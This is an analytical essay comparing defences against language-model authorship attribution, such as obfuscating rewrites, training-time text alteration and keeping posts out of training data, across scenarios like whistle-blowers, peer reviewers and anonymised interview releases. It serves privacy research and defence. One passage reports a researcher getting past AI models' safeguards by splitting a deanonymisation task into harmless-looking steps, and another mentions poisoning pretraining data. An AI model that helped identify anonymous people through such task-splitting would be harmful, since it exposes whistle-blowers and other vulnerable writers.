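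Altered text could plausibly end up in a future model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied how outsiders can get text into pretraining data, and found that public comments are a workable route while automated web advertisements probably aren't. It also cites evidence that poisoning a model in pretraining takes surprisingly few documents, however large the model is. But poisoning usually adds a behaviour that the rest of the data doesn't contradict, whereas a style defence has to outweigh correct information about the same person, which is probably harder.

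UPTON's method would also lose several of its advantages. It assumes that the attacker trains a classifier on one platform's authors, but a pretrained model learns about the employee from every site that mentions her, including pages by other people that her blog host can't edit. UPTON keeps the meaning of each post, so a model would still learn which subjects she writes about and what she thinks of them. The host can't check its edits either, because it would need a surrogate for a model that doesn't exist yet.

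No published experiment appears to have tested whether altering an author's signed texts makes a language model less able to identify the author from memory. The closest work, *TextCloak*, measures how much fine-tuning on altered text degrades a model's performance, but not whether the model can still name an author.

A direct test would continue an open model's pretraining on altered posts by some writers and unaltered posts by others, then ask it to identify who wrote new, unaltered texts. The results might not mean much at present, because outside researchers can only train open models. The one Desai and colleagues tested correctly attributed about 5% of Reddit comments with no defence, which leaves little accuracy for a defence to remove.

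Keeping posts out of training data may work better than altering them. Lermen and colleagues note that if memorisation contributes to these attacks, the threat would be smaller only on platforms that developers leave out of their training data. The Reddit results also suggest this, since Fable 5.2 correctly named who wrote 2% of the comments by people who had posted nothing in that community during the previous year. Those people may differ from active users in other ways, though. A host that asks crawlers to stay away also relies on every developer to comply.

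## Which defence fits which situation

A writer's options depend on which of her texts she can still change and on who already has copies of the others.

| | Test-time: word edits guided by an attribution model | Test-time: full rewrite by a language model | Training-time: altered signed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The writer | The writer, or a service that collects anonymous text | A platform that publishes many authors |
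| Deadline | When the anonymous text goes out | When the anonymous text goes out | When someone first copies the signed texts |
| Text that changes | The anonymous text | The anonymous text | Every signed text on the platform |
| Access to the attacker's model | Many queries, or a surrogate that resembles it | None | None, but a surrogate that resembles it |
| Other people's texts | Needed to train a surrogate | Not needed | Needed from everyone on the platform |
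| Attacker it assumes | Uses a classifier like the surrogate and doesn't expect the edits | Relies on style more than on facts | Trains a BERT-type model on the altered posts and keeps using it |
| Cost in wording | Odd synonyms and some changed meanings in one text | The writer's voice, and sometimes a fact | A few changed words in each signed post |

All three leave most of the content in place, so none of them helps much against an attacker who identifies writers by what their text shows they know.

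### A whistle-blower with a long signed record

The employee's firm can learn her style from her public blog and, as Wang points out, from the emails and reports she has written at work, and then try to identify her as the author of the complaint. In a 2024 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Wang reports that a basic method using only the most frequent words picks the right author from 40 candidates 70% of the time.

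A training-time defence applied by her blog host would change only her future blog posts. It would not change her emails, which may be better training text for an attacker because an email about work resembles a complaint about work more than a hobby blog does.

She therefore has to change the complaint. She can rewrite it with a small language model on her own computer or, if it is short, by herself. Wang describes studies in which ordinary people deliberately changed their style in a new 500-word essay, which reduced the accuracy of standard attribution models almost to chance. Wang also advises extra caution with longer texts and for people who need long-term anonymity.

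She may not have to publish her own prose. Many news organisations receive documents through SecureDrop, which lets sources contact journalists anonymously. If a journalist reports the facts without quoting her, the firm has no text of hers to attribute. But the firm will still learn from the story that someone knew about the hidden report, and she is one of the few people who did.

### A new user whose platform could alter every post

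A training-time defence has its best chance when no unaltered copies of someone's writing exist, as when she starts her first blog on a host that alters every post before publishing it. An attacker can then learn only from the altered posts. If the defence works, she can post an anonymous text years later as she wrote it, and the attacker's model will attribute it to another of the host's authors.

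The protection lasts only until the attacker gets hold of her unaltered writing. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem with faces in *Fawkes*, the paper that introduced the photo-altering tool. Because friends, employers and news sites post pictures that a person can't alter, the researchers advise users to remove name tags from group photos and to use privacy laws to have pictures taken down. A writer would have to watch for her guest articles, forum posts and reviews on other sites, and she can do little about the emails on her employer's servers.

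It is hard to say how many people could start with no earlier writing linked to their names. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey cited in Wang's review, 38% of 792 American adults said that things they had written under their own names were online. The figure is probably higher now, and it doesn't count text that isn't public.

Her posts would still show what she cares about and what she does for a living. PrivacyTools' *How to Counteract Forensic Linguistics* also warns that an analyst with nothing to compare a text against may be able to estimate the writer's age, gender and personality, which would shorten a list of suspects.

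### A peer reviewer whose papers the model knows

When the text under attack is a scientist's anonymous review, the scientist's signed texts are published papers, which commercial language models have already learned from. A training-time defence comes too late for those papers, and few scientists would let a publisher swap synonyms in new ones.

Rewriting a review helps hide who wrote it, as it did for the volunteers tested by Desai and colleagues. But people with long records are easier to identify to begin with. Opus 5.5 named the two most senior volunteers on 66% of their full reviews, compared with 23% for the other four.

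Desai and colleagues also sorted Fable 5.2's explanations by topic. The model tended to name the correct reviewer when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and the wrong one when it mentioned the review's layout. The correlations were weak to moderate, but they suggest that reviewers protect their anonymity more by dropping a favourite objection, or a request to cite their own paper, than by rearranging the headings.

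Some reviewers also give the attacker a reference text by submitting their own paper to the conference they review for. Many conferences publish both the anonymous submissions and the reviews. *ECHO* (2026) describes a way to link a review to the reviewer's own submission without a profile of the reviewer or any of their earlier reviews. Matching by subject alone could mislead the attacker, because a review resembles the paper it discusses, so the method combines signs of technical expertise with writing habits that persist across both documents. If the conference later accepts the submission and publishes its authors' names, the attacker can narrow the likely reviewers to those few people.

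The conference has simpler options than rewriting. It can publish fewer documents and keep its list of reviewers private, since that list made Fable 5.2 more accurate.

### An institution that releases interviews without names

In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. An attacker trying to identify the interviewees doesn't need samples of their style, because he can search the web for papers and staff pages that match what they said.

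Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 of the scientists' interviews and linked six to specific published works. Li used ordinary AI tools and a few plain-language prompts, and got around the models' safeguards by splitting the task into harmless-looking steps. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Scientists are probably easier to identify than other professionals because they publish their projects under their own names.

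Outsiders don't know who the interviewees were, so these counts can't show how many of the unverified guesses were also right. *AgentDoxx* therefore adds 822 artificial interviews built from public information about known people.

The institution can defend at test time by rewriting the transcripts before release. An ordinary style rewrite would do little, because the attacker searches for projects, not phrasing. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) provides a more suitable test, using 53 interviews from the same collection that an agent had already traced to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. Three models with web search try to identify the speaker from each rewrite, and a checklist of more than a thousand facts from the originals measures how much the rewrites keep. Anonymity and usefulness conflict, since the details useful to researchers are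 often the ones that identify the speaker.

An attacker can also combine texts that a collection labels with the same participant code. Ma and colleagues tested this on bloggers, with 16 rewritten posts in each set. The right blogger was among the attacker's top eight matches for 61% of bloggers when the posts were rewritten with their own method, 84% with JAMDEC and 94% with KiP. The institution could drop the codes, but then researchers couldn't follow one person across several texts. Rewriting also makes the data less accurate. On Reddit, Ma and colleagues' method preserved the sentiment of about 84% of posts, so a study of people's moods would be wrong about roughly one post in six.

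Ma and colleagues share their own Reddit collection only with verified researchers who agree not to identify anyone or pass the data on. They don't rely on rewriting to protect it. For a small set of detailed interviews, this kind of control probably protects participants better than any rewrite that keeps the interviews useful.

Training-time defences matter only if the collection keeps people's names, as the Enron emails do. Anyone can then use the collection to learn how the people in it write and attribute their other writing to them.

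### One person with several pseudonyms

Someone with one Reddit account for hobbies and another for a medical condition can't treat one as signed and the other as anonymous, because an attacker can learn the writing style of either account and use it to look for the other.

Lermen and colleagues imitated this situation by splitting Reddit users' histories in two and discarding comments from a one-year window around the split, as if each person had abandoned one account and later opened another. For 5,000 users, the attack had to find the matching half among 10,000 candidates. It correctly linked about a third of them at 99% precision. An older method that compared only which forums people had posted in linked almost nobody. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that the attack would link about 35% at 90% precision among a million candidates, though they call this a coarse estimate.

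A frontier model can also name the account that wrote a single comment, and each comment gives it another chance. In Desai and colleagues' test, Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 Reddit users at least once.

Rewriting the posts on both accounts hides their phrasing but not the facts that Lermen and colleagues' attack relies on, so keeping the accounts' subjects separate matters more. *I want to publish information privately*, a guide from the Privacy Guides community, recommends using a pseudonym only for its intended purpose and not carrying over one's usual writing style, login behaviour or online habits.

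If she does rewrite, running posts from every account through the same tool can leave a shared trace. Ma and colleagues reduce this trace by choosing all the rewrites together, which a platform that edits each post separately would not do.

### When the two defences cancel each other

Using both defences at once can undo the protection. In the two-author example, the platform published B's signed texts at 2 and A's at 8. B didn't know this and lowered the anonymous text from 8 to 3, so the model attributed the text to B.

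A platform could cause the same problem by running signed and pseudonymous posts through one editor. If the editor lowers B's rate from 8 to 2 in everything B writes, B's signed and pseudonymous posts both have a rate of 2. An attacker who learns from the signed posts then attributes the pseudonymous ones as well as if the platform had changed nothing.

UPTON's choice of target could create a similar problem, even though it moves each account separately. It moves each author towards their nearest neighbour, and if the platform treats a person's two accounts as two authors, that neighbour may be the person's other account. For example, if A's signed posts are at 2, B's signed posts are at 8 and B's pseudonymous account is at 7.5, UPTON would move B's two accounts towards each other.

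| Account | Usual rate | Nearest neighbour | Rate after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, signed | 2 | B's pseudonym | 4.8 |
| B, signed | 8 | B's pseudonym | 7.7 |
| B, pseudonymous | 7.5 | B, signed | 7.8 |

B's two accounts barely move because each only has to cross the narrow boundary between them. An attacker who learns from the signed posts places A at 4.8 and B at 7.7, so he attributes the pseudonymous posts, which are at 7.8, to B.

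All this is inferred from how the defences work rather than from experiments. No published experiment appears to have run a platform's editor over one person's signed and pseudonymous posts. In the closest evidence for text, from Zhai and colleagues, Mutant-X gave almost no protection against an attacker who had trained on its output.

Research on images suggests the same. Shan and colleagues explain that a model trained on a person's altered photographs still recognises the person in altered photographs and fails only on normal ones. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports that models trained on several kinds of protected pictures classify by the added pattern. When a test picture carried the pattern of another class, the models assigned it to that class.

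The effect should be weaker with an editor that gives everyone nearly the same style, since retraining helped the attacker much less against Khan and colleagues' rewrites. A platform that makes light edits is safer if it alters signed posts and leaves pseudonymous ones alone, or if it shifts the style of each of a person's accounts in a different direction. The second option requires the platform to know which accounts belong to the same person, and an attacker would want to steal a list of those links.

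A writer can create the same match without a platform if she uses one AI assistant both to draft her work emails and to disguise her complaint. The firm may then have hundreds of examples of how that assistant rewrites her prose. If she suspects that her blog host alters her posts, she should also test her complaint against the published versions, because an attacker copies those.

### Altering people's words without asking them

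Wang and colleagues designed UPTON partly because obfuscation tools are hard for non-technical people to use, and they wanted platforms to do the work instead. But a platform that does this changes text signed by people who may never write anonymously. Wang and colleagues accept that this could erase some of the individuality of writers with a strong personal style. Even a light edit can do harm, such as changing "suggests" to "shows" in a scientist's description of a result.

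Asking permission would be fairer but would weaken the defence, because in the two-author example B is well protected only if A's posts change too. If A agrees, A becomes the suspect for whatever B writes anonymously. Anyone asking honestly would have to tell A this, and people who never post anonymously would have little reason to agree.

Ma and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own method, which makes a person's posts resemble those of nearby users. They recommend checking whether false attributions fall mostly on particular people and adding safeguards where the group is small or sensitive, and workplaces are often both.

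Blog hosts also have little incentive to run a training-time defence. They would pay for the computing, delay each post by several seconds and handle complaints from writers, while the benefit would go to people who post anonymously somewhere else. If a host sold its archive to AI developers, the defence would make that archive less valuable. Sites that depend on anonymous contributions, such as Glassdoor, have a better reason to offer rewriting, because people who feel exposed stop contributing.

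Ma and colleagues' method needs less than three seconds a post, so computing requirements are less of an obstacle than when Wang and colleagues ruled out large language models, and consent is now the harder problem.

Platforms can also make signed texts harder to collect without changing them. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast outside programs can request user data, detecting automated scraping and restricting bulk exports. These measures would hinder someone trying to identify thousands of people, but they wouldn't stop a firm from copying one employee's blog by hand.

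### Rewriting services already in use

Companies that run staff surveys have begun to offer test-time rewriting. In TechTarget's *Generative AI could make employee surveys truly anonymous*, Wojtek Kubik of the survey company Qualtrics said that he could probably recognise some members of his team from their writing, and that Qualtrics was testing AI rewriting of written answers. Eletive's *Release Notes October 14, 2025* announced an assistant for its survey software that rewrites comments "to reduce identifiable writing styles", but gave no measurements of how well this works.

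Kubik said that employers usually require groups of 30 to 50 people to protect written answers, and that rewriting the answers would let them survey smaller groups. Smaller groups could leave staff less safe than before. Cutting the group from 40 people to eight raises the chance of correctly guessing the writer at random from 2.5% to 12.5%. In a team of eight, the subject of a comment may also be enough to identify who wrote it, however thoroughly the software changes the style.

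Staff also have to trust the rewriting company, whose customer is their employer. The service receives each comment before disguising it, so a leak or a court order could expose every original. *Stylometry*, from the makers of the Whonix operating system for anonymous browsing, advises people to assume that cloud AI services log all conversations. It adds that a website can recognise visitors by their typing rhythm, and recommends running an AI model on the user's own machine, ideally offline. A platform that alters signed posts but keeps the originals creates a similar risk, because anyone who obtains the originals has clean training text for every author.

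Advice for sources often starts with how they connect. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wants newsrooms' tip pages to warn people against making contact from work or on workplace devices. SecureDrop recommends that sources use their own computer, public Wi-Fi and Tor Browser, which hides where a user is connecting from. These steps don't disguise a source's writing style, so a source who sends her own written account also needs advice on how to do that.

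That advice is inconsistent. Whonix, citing an older study, says that people can defeat attribution by deliberately changing their style or imitating another author, but that machine translation doesn't work. Wang recommends translating a text into another language and back with a program that runs locally. The experiments support a position between these two, since round-trip translation lowered the accuracy of Rao and colleagues' classifier, but by less than half.

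Wang also wrote in January 2024 that no existing software was suitable for general users, mainly because it was difficult to deliver. Someone who monitors internet traffic can see that a person has contacted an online rewriting service, even without seeing the text. In a country that watches its dissidents, this could draw attention to a writer before she has published anything.

### Text that looks machine-written

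A rewrite that hides the author can still look AI-written. Desai and colleagues tested whether frontier models could tell who wrote a text and who had its ideas. When a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the prose, Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as AI-written 81% of the time. The test included texts with very light AI editing, so full rewrites are probably easier to spot.

Fable 5.2 also correctly attributed the ideas in 99% of these texts to a person. So a regulator could use a model to check whether a person probably supplied the allegations in the employee's rewritten complaint, instead of dismissing it as machine-made. But the firm could still publicly call the complaint AI-generated, and many readers wouldn't look further.

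Machine prose looks less suspicious where it is common. The detector Pangram labelled about half of the public journal reviews in Desai and colleagues' collection as AI-written, so a reviewer who rewrites a report with a language model is unlikely to stand out. Rewriting every answer in a staff survey protects all respondents in the same way. But a single complaint in polished AI prose stands out at a firm where people write their own, and the firm may infer that the writer expected it to try to identify her.
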